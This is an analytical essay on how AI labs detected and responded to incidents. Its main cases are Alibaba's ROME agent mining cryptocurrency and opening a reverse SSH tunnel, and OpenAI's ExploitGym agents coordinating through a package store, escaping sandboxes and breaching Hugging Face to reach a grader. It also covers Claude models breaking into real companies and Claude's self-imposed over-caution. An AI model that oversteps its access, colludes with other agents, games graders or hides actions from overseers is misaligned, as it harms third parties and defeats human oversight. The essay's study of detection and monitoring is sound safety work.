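| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Faulty word selection | 26 August 2025 | 4 September | 9 |
| Lower default effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Lost reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Limits on answer length | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

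Six cases are too few to establish a trend, but they don't suggest that detection became faster. Anthropic did begin investigating soon after the first change, in early March, whereas in 2025 it had waited about three weeks. It could also immediately rule out a fault in the systems running the models, possibly because of the earlier reforms. The length limits lasted only four days because engineers already investigating removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

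The 34 days for the effort setting reflect Anthropic's delay in accepting that users disliked the trade-off between intelligence and speed, not a failure to detect the change. Anthropic had made the change deliberately and told users about it in the product. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. When users complained, Anthropic first made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default.

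The bug that lost Claude's reasoning is a better comparison with 2025, and it was hard to find for much the same reasons. Anthropic again struggled to distinguish the reports from ordinary feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems at first. A test that runs without an hour's break would never have triggered the bug, and two unrelated experiments helped to hide it from staff. Anthropic had aimed its 2025 reforms mainly at the servers, but these faults were in the product built on top of them. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes "wildly different symptoms" that depended on when people used the product and which features they used.

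Users had supplied unusually good evidence. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD, analysed more than 6,800 coding sessions and found that incidents in which Claude gave up early, avoided responsibility or asked for needless permission had risen from none in early March to about ten a day. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, adds that Laurenzo also found Claude was reading less of the code before editing it, and linked the change to shallower reasoning.

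Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied as bcherny that Anthropic had started hiding the model's reasoning from view, but that this did not affect the reasoning itself. This was a fair objection to part of the analysis, but it didn't explain why Claude was behaving differently. Nolan also quotes a Microsoft researcher who found Claude sloppy and repetitive even with the effort set to maximum, so a lower default could not explain his experience. The lost reasoning might explain it, although one user's bad two weeks could also be chance.

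After reading Anthropic's explanation, Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints had been "grounded in real problems". The explanation may not cover all of them, because Laurenzo's analysis dated the start of the decline to late February, before any of the three changes. Anthropic has since said it will have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code, test every change to the system prompt on each model, and introduce risky changes gradually.

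### Suspicions of deliberate degradation

Both times, Anthropic denied making Claude worse on purpose. In 2025, it said it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. Nolan reports that in April 2026, users and some competitors suspected otherwise because the company seemed short of computing power. The bugs support Anthropic's account, but the lower effort setting fits it less well, since the company had knowingly accepted slightly worse answers in return for speed and lower usage.

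Users soon had a stronger reason for suspicion. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic had covertly limited the new model's usefulness for AI research. The system card described the policy, but users got no notice when it applied. Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible (Willison, 2026). A user who gets a poor answer about AI research can no longer assume that chance and bugs are the only likely causes.

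Later in 2026, users accused Claude of sabotaging their AI research. In El Observador's *Anthropic niega que Claude “sabotee” trabajos*, Anthropic's Edwin Arbus says the company limited Fable 5.2's abilities in AI research but did not train Claude to sabotage work. He attributes much of the behaviour to excessive caution, in which Claude sticks too closely to rules it has made for itself during long tasks. Some accusers relied on Claude's admissions, but Drew Breunig, a software founder, pointed out that a model usually apologises when a disappointed user confronts it, whether or not its choices were bad. Arbus also says the caution occurs outside AI research and in models without the new limits. Users could check this by giving several models equally difficult tasks on different subjects and comparing how often the work goes wrong.

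## Alibaba's firewall alerts and the ROME agent

Unlike the vague complaints about Claude, which had ordinary causes, the first evidence about ROME was specific and alarming. ROME is a coding agent built by research teams linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers started with an ordinary explanation, then concluded that their own agent had been mining cryptocurrency on the training servers.

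Nearly everything outsiders know about the incident comes from a few paragraphs of *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper whose lead author is Weixun Wang. Most of the paper describes how the team built ROME and its training software. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) describes ROME as an open-source model with 30 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Part of ROME's training was reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempted tasks by using tools and running code in a sandbox.

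### The first explanations

Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. The alerts were severe and varied, and included attempts to reach parts of the company's internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital money. According to the paper, the first signal came from these alerts rather than from the graphs that track a model's progress in training.

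The team called an urgent meeting and treated the alerts as a conventional security incident. The paper's examples of such an incident are misconfigured rules for outgoing connections and a break-in by an outsider.

A break-in was a sensible guess, because training servers contain many graphics chips (GPUs), which can also mine cryptocurrency, and criminals had already attacked Alibaba's cloud to mine it. ITPro's *Alibaba ECS instances targeted in new cryptojacking campaign* describes hackers who switched off security features on rented servers and used the machines to mine a currency called Monero. Trend Micro, the security company that discovered the campaign, linked this kind of attack to several groups. Some of the groups' software also removed rival mining software from the machines it took over.

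Either explanation could have led the team to look in the wrong place. An engineer who suspects a break-in looks for stolen passwords and malicious software, and one who suspects a bad firewall rule checks the rules, but neither has much reason to examine what the model was doing.

A bad firewall rule could also have been only part of the explanation. Such a rule can let forbidden traffic out or raise an alarm about harmless traffic, but if the cryptocurrency mining was real, some person or program had started it.

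### What the recurrence showed

The violations came back intermittently, over several training runs and with no clear pattern in time. The paper presents this as the turning point.

A single recurrence can change which cause is more likely, as an invented example shows. Suppose engineers find and repair a faulty firewall rule, but the alerts return. If the alerts would return 10% of the time after a one-off misconfiguration was repaired and 80% of the time if an agent was causing them, the odds of an agent over a misconfiguration increase eightfold. Odds of 1 to 6 become 8 to 6, so an agent is now the more likely cause.

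But fixing a firewall rule wouldn't stop an intruder either, so the alerts' return doesn't show whether an intruder or the agent caused them. The table adds an intruder as the third explanation and, as the next piece of evidence, whether the alerts coincide with the agent's activity.

| Explanation | Probability at first | Chance of recurrence after repair | Probability after recurrence | Chance that alerts match the agent's activity | Probability after a match |
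|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off misconfiguration | 60% | 10% | 16% | 20% | 12.5% |
| Outside intruder | 30% | 80% | 63% | 5% | 12.5% |
| The agent | 10% | 80% | 21% | 90% | 75% |

On these figures, the recurrence of the alerts makes an intruder the most likely cause. It also roughly doubles the probability that the agent was the cause, mostly because it makes a misconfiguration less likely. The agent becomes the most likely cause only once the match between the alerts and its activity is taken into account.

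The factor of eight also depends on the repair, and *Let It Flow* doesn't mention any repair before the alerts returned. If there was none, a misconfiguration might also recur 80% of the time, and the recurrence would not change the odds between a misconfiguration and the agent. Even after a repair, 10% may be too low, because engineers sometimes fix only one of two causes, as Anthropic's did with Claude's faulty word selection. A further recurrence would not multiply the odds by eight again, because if the first repair missed the fault, the alerts will keep returning for the same reason.

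The alerts' irregular timing was also evidence about their cause. A bad firewall rule should raise alerts whenever ordinary traffic breaks it, and a scheduled program would raise them at regular times. Criminals' mining software earns money only while it runs, so it has reason to run continuously until someone removes it. An agent in training behaves differently across attempts at the same task, so it could easily produce scattered bursts. But an intruder who wants to avoid notice might also mine in bursts, so the timing should have shifted the team's view only moderately. The timing would be stronger evidence if each run had used newly installed machines, which an earlier intruder would no longer control, but the paper doesn't report whether it did.

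### Matching alerts to training records

The team then compared the alert times with its training records. The suspicious outgoing traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. In the model's logs for those episodes, the team saw the agent starting the steps that led to the traffic.

The firewall records and the training records were each of limited use alone. A firewall can record when a server made a connection and where it went, but not why. The training records contain the agent's actions, but the team trained ROME on more than a million recorded attempts at tasks, far too many for people to read through on the chance of finding a problem. The alert times narrowed the search to a few episodes.

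Such a match is more convincing if the agent spent little of the period running code. If it was running code 20% of the time, the chance that ten unrelated alerts would all fall within that time is about one in ten million. If it was running code 95% of the time, the chance is about 60%, and the match would be very weak evidence. Reinforcement learning often involves many episodes at once, so a match on time alone may be nearly worthless. Investigators also need to match each alert to the server and sandbox that the traffic came from. The paper refers to "specific episodes", which suggests that the team did this kind of matching, but it doesn't explain how.

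This sort of comparison takes fairly little work if a laboratory has prepared for it. The laboratory has to synchronize the clocks on the two systems, record which sandbox was using which network address, and keep both sets of records long enough. If the training records expire after a week, an alert from last month may be impossible to explain.

Even an exact match can't show where the idea for the mining came from. ROME's training tasks drew on more than 20,000 public software projects. If one of them contained a hidden mining program, the agent could have started it by building or testing the software in the normal way. The alerts would still recur and coincide with the agent's activity, and the logs would still show the agent running the code. A misbehaving agent would produce the same three findings, so they don't change the relative odds of the two explanations.

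Sorting the alerts by task could distinguish between the two explanations. If the alerts all came from a few software projects, the projects' files would be the likely cause, whereas alerts from dozens of unrelated tasks would point to the model. The team could also run the suspected projects without the agent and see whether the traffic appeared. The paper reports neither check, but it does state that the agent started the relevant steps "proactively", which would be an odd way to describe an agent that had only run a project's own tests.

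### What the agent did and why

In what the paper calls the most striking instance, the agent opened a *reverse SSH tunnel* to a computer outside Alibaba. Such a tunnel is an encrypted connection that starts inside a protected network and lets an outside machine send traffic back in, even if the firewall blocks incoming connections. The team also found that GPUs meant for training had been used to mine cryptocurrency, which raised costs and created legal risk. Neither the tunnel nor the mining was requested in the tasks or needed to complete them.

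The paper does not really explain the motive. It calls the behaviours "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning, which is confusing because something instrumental is a means to an end and a side effect is not. Several news reports treated the behaviours as a means to an end. The Block wrote that the agent had apparently decided that more computing power and money would help it complete its tasks. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected the case to instrumental convergence, as one commenter had done with the shutdown tests.

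Nothing in the published account shows the agent reasoning in this way. Ordinary reward hacking doesn't fit well either, since mining would not make code pass its tests. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* says it is unclear what prompted the mining and suggests that ROME's training data might have included material about it. Reinforcement learning could then have preserved the habit by accident, because training may reward irrelevant actions along with useful ones when an attempt succeeds.

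The tunnel could have had a more ordinary purpose than escape. Programmers sometimes use tunnels to reach a program on a machine they can't connect to directly, and an agent might copy the technique while testing a web server. This is a guess, but a few lines of the agent's transcript would probably confirm it or rule it out. Without them, people outside the team can't tell whether the agent knew it was exceeding its permissions, so they can't classify the case as misalignment or as a mistake.

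The paper doesn't make clear whether the agent was ROME. It refers only to "the agent", in a section about preparing training data, for which the team had several different models attempt tasks. One set of examples came from stronger "teacher" models, including a large Qwen model and Claude. But the team matched the alerts to its reinforcement-learning records and attributes the behaviour to that stage of training, so the agent was probably an earlier version of ROME.

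### Whether outsiders can rule out a human

The published account does not include logs, dates, the number of alerts or the amount of cryptocurrency the agent mined, so readers have to trust the team's interpretation of records that only the team has seen.

A person could have been involved in several ways. An employee might have used the company's GPUs to mine and let the agent take the blame. An outsider might have put a prompt injection in a file or web page that the agent read. This would be consistent with the paper's statement that the task prompts did not request mining, because the instructions would have been in the file or page. The team might also have misread its logs, perhaps by assuming that the agent had written a program it had only started.

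Mining by an employee is hard to reconcile with the logs as the paper describes them. An employee who mined directly would not normally leave the commands in the agent's records, and one who mined through the agent would have had to tamper with its tasks. The team also seems unlikely to have invented the incident, because it makes their own sandbox and security look bad and they did little to publicise it. Live Science says the paper was uploaded on 31 December 2025, but the incident attracted wide attention only in March 2026, when Alexander Long, head of the AI company Pluralis, posted the passage on X. Prompt injection and malicious project files are harder to rule out.

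The team probably knows which account was set to receive the mining proceeds and which computer was at the other end of the tunnel, but the paper identifies neither. Both facts would help a great deal in finding the source of the behaviour. If the account belonged to a known criminal group, hidden malware or an injection would be by far the most likely source. If the agent had created the account itself during the episode, it would be hard to believe that a person was responsible.

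Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) and The Block both say that the researchers and Alibaba did not immediately respond to requests for more information, and no fuller account appears to have followed.

Later references to the incident add no independent support. OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026) is an entry in a public database of AI incidents. Software wrote the entry's summary from news coverage, and the database carries a disclaimer that its contents are not the OECD's official views. By October 2026, *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) was citing the mining and the tunnel as established facts. All of these go back to the same few paragraphs in the original paper, so reading six reports of the incident provides little more evidence than reading the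 paper alone.

On that evidence, the agent probably ran the code that caused the alerts. The team gave up an ordinary explanation only after comparing two sets of records, and it read the logs for the relevant episodes. Whether the model came up with the mining by itself is much less certain.

### What the team changed

After tracing the alerts, the team collected the logs from its whole dataset and sorted the problems into three groups. *Safety and security* covers harmful actions, whether the agent takes them spontaneously or because someone has manipulated it. *Controllability* covers keeping to the limits that people set, and *trustworthiness* covers honest behaviour that people can check. The team was right to search beyond the one alarming case, because other episodes might have contained similar behaviour that never set off the firewall.

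To make new training data, the team then built a system that hides traps in ordinary tasks, for example by nudging an agent that is editing code to change protected system files as a shortcut. The traps can be in the instructions, the project's files or the tools. For each kind of problem, the team produced "golden" examples in which the agent does the job safely, and used them in later training.

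These traps are more like an attack than like the incident as the team understood it. If the agent began mining without any encouragement, training it to resist encouragement may not address the cause. The safe examples could still help, since they show the agent finishing its work within its limits, but the paper's account of the incident doesn't include how often violations occurred after the new training.

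Axios and Live Science also report that the team tightened the agent's restrictions, though the paper describes only the analysis and the training data as part of the team's response. Tighter limits on outgoing connections would have helped from the first morning, before the team knew whether it was dealing with an intruder, a hidden mining program or a misbehaving agent, because they work against all three.

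Where a laboratory checks those limits also matters. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* considers a rule that lists the computers an agent may contact and compares the list with what the agent's tools record. Such a rule could have flagged the tunnel if the agent had opened it through a tool that records destinations, but not if the agent had opened it from inside a typed command. Alibaba's firewall was outside the sandbox and monitored the traffic itself, so it didn't depend on the tools' records. With a firewall that blocks forbidden connections and logs each attempt, the team could also count the attempts before and after retraining to see whether the agent had stopped trying.

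## Warnings OpenAI saw before the Hugging Face breach

On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious network activity to agents in one of the company's own tests. They found the source more easily than Alibaba's researchers, who had to compare two sets of records before they suspected their own agent of causing a similar alert. OpenAI's staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Two weeks later, agents taking the same test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

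The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether an agent can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and relied on sandboxes to contain the agents. The agents could install software from Artifactory, a package store on OpenAI's internal network. They misused this store throughout the incident to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the fullest account of what the company's staff saw and did.

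| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Began leaving notes in the package store during training | No known response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the store | An internal team noticed an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the store during an ExploitGym run | Responders traced an alert to the run, and on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
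| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Responders found the compromise, rebuilt the store and let cyber evaluations resume |
| 8–9 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | No known response |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No known response |
| 16–17 July | Still had access to the rebuilt store | OpenAI learned of the breach and asked Hugging Face whether it affected OpenAI's data |
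| 19–20 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure | Responders traced an alert to ExploitGym, began shutting it down, and then made the connection to Hugging Face |

### Notes in the package store

On 12 May, an agent in training needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It left a note in the store asking other agents to upload the file, and they soon found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents had used the store to reach the internet, partly by using information from the notes. An internal team noticed some of this at about the same time. OpenAI has not identified the team or explained what the team did next.

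The team could easily have concluded, correctly, that somebody had built a bad task and left a permission too loose. The file was missing, and OpenAI had given the agents a shared login for the store, so they could leave notes without breaking into anything. But the team could also have known that two barriers had failed, because the agents had found a way to contact one another and a way onto the internet.

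A sensible next step was to list the files that agents had written to the store and see which training runs they came from. This would probably have taken a few hours, without pausing training. A pause would have been much more expensive, since it leaves costly computers idle and delays a model, and a note about a missing file hardly justified that. OpenAI could also have taken the intermediate step of withdrawing the shared login, which it eventually did in July.

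In May, it was hard to see that waiting risked training the next model while the fault was still there, as happened with the goblins. According to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI began training a new, "highly persistent" model on 11 June with access to the same store and the messages in it. That model later did most of the hacking.

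An outside researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, later found evidence of more worrying activity. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters story, describes how agents hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and sent oddly formatted files to the company's servers as early as 13 May. Researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were looking for a way in, but saw no sign that they had found one. Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, called the activity a "clear warning sign". OpenAI says it had already disclosed the 13 May event. Nothing suggests that its staff saw the probing at the time, so they failed to detect this warning, whereas the internal team had seen the messages and the internet access.

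### An alarm from a hacking test

The alert on 27 June was for a port sweep, in which a program tries many connection points on a network to see which ones respond. Responders linked the sweep to an ExploitGym run. They found that the agents were using the package store to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network.

The on-call staff had strong evidence that the sandboxes had failed, whatever the agents were trying to do. Agents in separate, working sandboxes could not have exchanged messages or moved around the company's network. The staff may have reasoned that a hacking test is bound to set off hacking alarms. Most alerts from such a test probably are harmless, and a team that stopped for every one would never finish, but this explains only the port sweep.

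Finding the source may even have reassured them. Security staff investigating an alert usually fear an outside intruder, and they can often close the case once they learn that a colleague's test produced the traffic. At Alibaba, however, learning that the company's own agent was responsible made the case more alarming.

OpenAI later established that agents had gained administrator rights over the store the previous evening and created two administrator accounts. Checking the list of administrators on 27 June would have taken minutes and had a good chance of revealing these accounts. Responders did not discover the compromise until 5 July.

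Stopping the run would also have cost less than stopping training, because OpenAI could repeat the evaluation later. Under the containment rule from the first section, the decision depends heavily on the exact cost. Suppose a three-day stop costs $100,000, a real problem would do $20 million of damage, and there is a 20% chance of that damage happening within the three days. Stopping is then worthwhile if the probability of a real problem is above 2.5%. If the stop also delays a product, bringing the cost to $1 million, the threshold rises to 25%. These figures are invented, but the on-call advice is much easier to defend if the actual cost was closer to $1 million. Even then, staff could have cut off that run's access to the store without interrupting the rest of the company's work.

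### A quick repair

The agents kept using the store so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that somebody other than OpenAI's staff had administrator-level control of it. They took the store offline, preserved its contents and cancelled the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was running about five and a half hours after they opened a security incident. They also blocked the routes the agents had used and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

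This was a fast repair of a real flaw in another company's software, and the explanation was mundane. But the agents soon got out again. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they put the start of the earliest new runs in their data at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. Roughly three hours later, agents reached a public website. They used a different flaw, so the original repair may well have worked.

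Waiting would have been easier at this point than at any other before the breach, because OpenAI had already paused a number of evaluations and a longer pause would only have meant further delay. The easiest next step was to read the messages in the preserved copy of the store. Anyone who did would have seen agents sharing credentials and techniques, and would have had reason to ask whether the agents would look for another flaw.

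### The breach and its discovery

OpenAI's new ExploitGym experiments involved tens of thousands of agents. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them used the main new message board, where they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. They also found that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

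Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. OpenAI's responders had found an internal server under unauthorised control 11 days earlier, and its staff had known since June that agents were using that server to move around the network. Although the obvious assumption was that criminals had launched the agents that attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI could have searched its own network records for traffic to Hugging Face without pausing anything, and it doesn't mention doing so.

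By then it was too late to protect Hugging Face, but OpenAI's own systems were still at risk. On 19 July, agents gained control of part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

That alert came at 12:03 UTC. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the test about five and a half hours later. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. It had already replaced two because of the breach, which is how OpenAI realised that its agents were probably the attackers.

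### Why the agents kept looking for a way out

Each time, OpenAI's responders could have asked how the agents had got through and why they had tried. The July repair dealt only with how they had got through. That may be enough against a human intruder, who can lose access and give up. But an AI company keeps starting new agents, and each may have the same reason to look for a way out. If each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a new flaw, the chance that at least one of 20,000 agents finds one is about 86%. If the agents can exchange messages, that agent can tell the others how to use the flaw.

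Much of the reason was that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's version of the test, and some of the tasks are probably impossible. Agents with unsolved tasks and a large budget kept looking for other ways to get a passing score. The unsolved tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed off-limits infrastructure during one of the training runs that produced the main model, and that the training sometimes rewarded them for it. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) adds that OpenAI had trained this model to be unusually persistent and to work more collaboratively with other agents.

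The agents' chains of thought show why they chose Hugging Face. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the secret codes that ExploitGym accepts as proof of a successful hack. But they had read the research paper that describes the test, and expected a grader to examine their transcripts and reject any code they had not obtained in the intended way. They hoped Hugging Face would hold information about this grader. Wijk and colleagues used software to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the peak of recruitment. It classified about 60 as mainly trying to understand or reach the grader, and about 30 as mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' transcripts. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI's grader never examined transcripts.

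Someone who knew in early July that the agents were looking for material about a test could have predicted that they were likely to try sites that host such material. One agent had already searched Hugging Face for this reason on 13 May. Knowing only about the weakness in the package store would have given no reason to expect an attack on another company.

The motive also suggests other remedies. OpenAI could have removed the unsolved tasks, or told agents that they could stop and report a task as impossible. The ExploitGym paper had estimated that 30% to 40% of the target programs might be impossible to exploit in the intended way. OpenAI could also have tested this explanation with little effort by comparing the list of unsolved tasks with the tasks of the agents that had posted messages. It is uncertain how much these remedies would have helped, because by July the main model had already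 trained with access to the old message board.

The rebuild had erased the messages from the working store, but agents created a new board within two days. The agent that started the main board apparently didn't know about earlier ones. It might have picked up the habit in training, or the idea might occur to any capable agent that is stuck and notices others using the same store. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving the same tasks to a similar model that had never trained with a message board.

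By the definition used here, the attack was misalignment and not a mistake, because agents often wrote that it was outside their task. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged this but reasoned that its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. A few held back for ethical reasons, and at least one refused to join. None told a human, and a search of all the transcripts found at most six agents that had considered doing so.

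This evidence is incomplete. Almost all the data that Wijk and colleagues reviewed dates from 7 July or later, so it can't show what agents were thinking in May. OpenAI's handling of the warnings was outside their remit. They had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and suspect that they missed others. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had faked, although every case they found was a small and obvious test.

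OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published findings, but the investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions without a note in the text. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that they made some drafting and editing decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, though they stand by their conclusions. The broad findings about scale are probably reliable, since they come from the message board as well as the transcripts, but the percentages for motives are rougher.

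### Warnings that stayed separate

By 5 July, OpenAI's staff had seen evidence of the problem on three occasions, but the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board or did not understand its significance. They were therefore assessing a compromised server without realising that agents were helping one another to compromise it.

An invented example shows how much such separation can matter. Suppose a serious problem has a 1% prior probability, and each of three signs is five times as likely to appear if the problem is real. Someone who knows about one sign should put the probability at about 5%, while someone who knows about all three should put it at about 56% if the signs are independent. The signs at OpenAI were not independent, because they all involved the same store. But even if the second and third signs each only triple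 the odds, the probability is about 31%. With an investigation threshold of 10%, three people who each knew about one sign could reasonably drop the matter, even though their combined evidence would put the probability well above the threshold.

OpenAI's partial explanation for the gap is that new kinds of agent behaviour do not always fit existing categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising them can require specialists from several teams. The message board is an example. The agents had a valid login, so a security engineer would have found no break-in to repair. The messages were mostly evidence about what the models had learned, which is a subject for the people who train them, but the June alert went to security responders. OpenAI's monitoring of chains of thought could have given both groups the same evidence, but it had concentrated on staff use of coding agents rather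 than on research runs.

A sentence in the record of the June alert saying that agents in separate sandboxes were in contact might have been enough, if the right people had read it before 7 July. It would have needed to explain why this mattered, because a busy manager could see "Agents are using Artifactory as a message board" as a curiosity but would find it harder to ignore "Anything one agent discovers, the others can now use."

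Poor communication may not be the whole explanation. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times investigation, which reports that two employees emailed top executives months earlier to say that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The Times saw the messages, but the employees are anonymous and their warning was about monitoring in general, not the message board. If the account is right, at least some leaders had been told about the poor monitoring that later hid the problem from them. The account also suggests that staff who wanted to stop a test could expect resistance.

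### Whether the signs only look obvious now

OpenAI conceded in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quotes the company as saying that they "should have". "Should" is the stronger admission because it means that OpenAI made the wrong decision given what it knew, not only that an earlier response was possible.

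Critics judge OpenAI more harshly. Marcus thinks it should replace its management. Other commentators find its inaction inexplicable, because staff who see supposedly isolated agents exchanging messages already know something is wrong. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concludes that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings.

Such judgements may well suffer from *hindsight bias*, the tendency, once we know an event happened, to see it as more predictable than it was. OpenAI reconstructed its timeline after the breach, partly by searching millions of agent runs. The timeline reads like a steady progression towards Hugging Face, but staff at the time had seen only a few of its dozens of entries. They were presumably also dealing with other oddities that led nowhere and that nobody has written up. OpenAI has not published how many alerts its cyber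 evaluations produced, or how many looked as bad as the one on 27 June. No group of agents was known to have carried out such an attack before, so staff had no base rate to consult.

This defence is strongest for May. An agent had asked for a missing file, other agents had copied it, and nobody outside the company was known to have been harmed. A team that knew all this could reasonably have treated it as a fault to fix later, though it should still have told someone.

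The hindsight objection is weaker for June. The responders knew that agents in a hacking test were in contact with one another and using a shared server to move around the network. They could tell from this that the test was no longer under the conditions that made it safe to run, even without foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face. Hindsight also cannot explain the emails that employees reportedly sent months beforehand.

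OpenAI's responders began stopping ExploitGym on 19 July, when they had no indication of any link to Hugging Face. They could therefore see a reason to stop it without hindsight. The comparison with the earlier warnings isn't exact, because by 19 July the agents were doing more damage and responders had traced trouble to the same package store at least three times.

It is less clear that acting on any one warning would have prevented the breach. If the on-call staff had stopped the June run, OpenAI might still have started new runs in July with the same tasks and model. The decision to resume on 7 July probably mattered most. If OpenAI had waited until somebody had read the preserved messages, it would at least have known that the agents were cooperating before it launched tens of thousands more.

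OpenAI could test how much hindsight is distorting the debate. It could take the alert records from May to July, remove any information about later events, and mix them with records of alerts that led to no incident. Experienced responders from outside the company could then choose which alerts to escalate. If most of them chose the 27 June alert, the decision not to stop would look like a mistake given the evidence available at the time. If they passed over it as often as the others, critics would have to blame OpenAI's procedures instead of its on-call staff.

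The same caution applies to OpenAI's assurances about the future. The company now uses chain-of-thought monitoring, supported by a new rule on pausing, and says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents were often explicit about what they were doing. But OpenAI expanded the monitoring after the incident, when it knew what behaviour to look for, so success on these transcripts is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch unfamiliar behaviour.

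## Anthropic's search of its old evaluation transcripts

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic runs similar hacking tests on its Claude models, and two days later it began searching its own records for signs of the same problem. No alarm had gone off at Anthropic and no victim had complained, so the only anomaly it knew of was OpenAI's.

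### What the July search found

Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). On Thursday 23 July, the first day of the search, staff found transcripts in which Claude might have been online, and they stopped all the company's cyber evaluations. By Friday they had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July.

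All three incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside company, built the tests. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because its web address matched the name of the fictional target. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations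 before it published, and neither had noticed anything.

The break-ins occurred in six runs, or about 1 in 23,500. A quick check of 1,000 random runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of them. It might still have revealed the open internet connection, because many harmless runs in the same environments could have used it too.

### A fourth case and a larger search

In its July search, Anthropic relied on AI agents to find the relevant records, and the agents missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across the set in August while gathering material for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. The transcripts showed a fourth break-in, in January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

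Anthropic then ran a much wider search, which it described in an assessment published in September. The search covered roughly 481 million transcripts, including records from training and from many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs in total, and no others of similar or worse severity.

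Only about one flagged transcript in 1.3 million came from a break-in. Security staff would soon ignore an alarm that unreliable, but a model read these transcripts, so the false alarms took computing time and little human attention. The first scan was meant to discard most of the records without discarding a real case.

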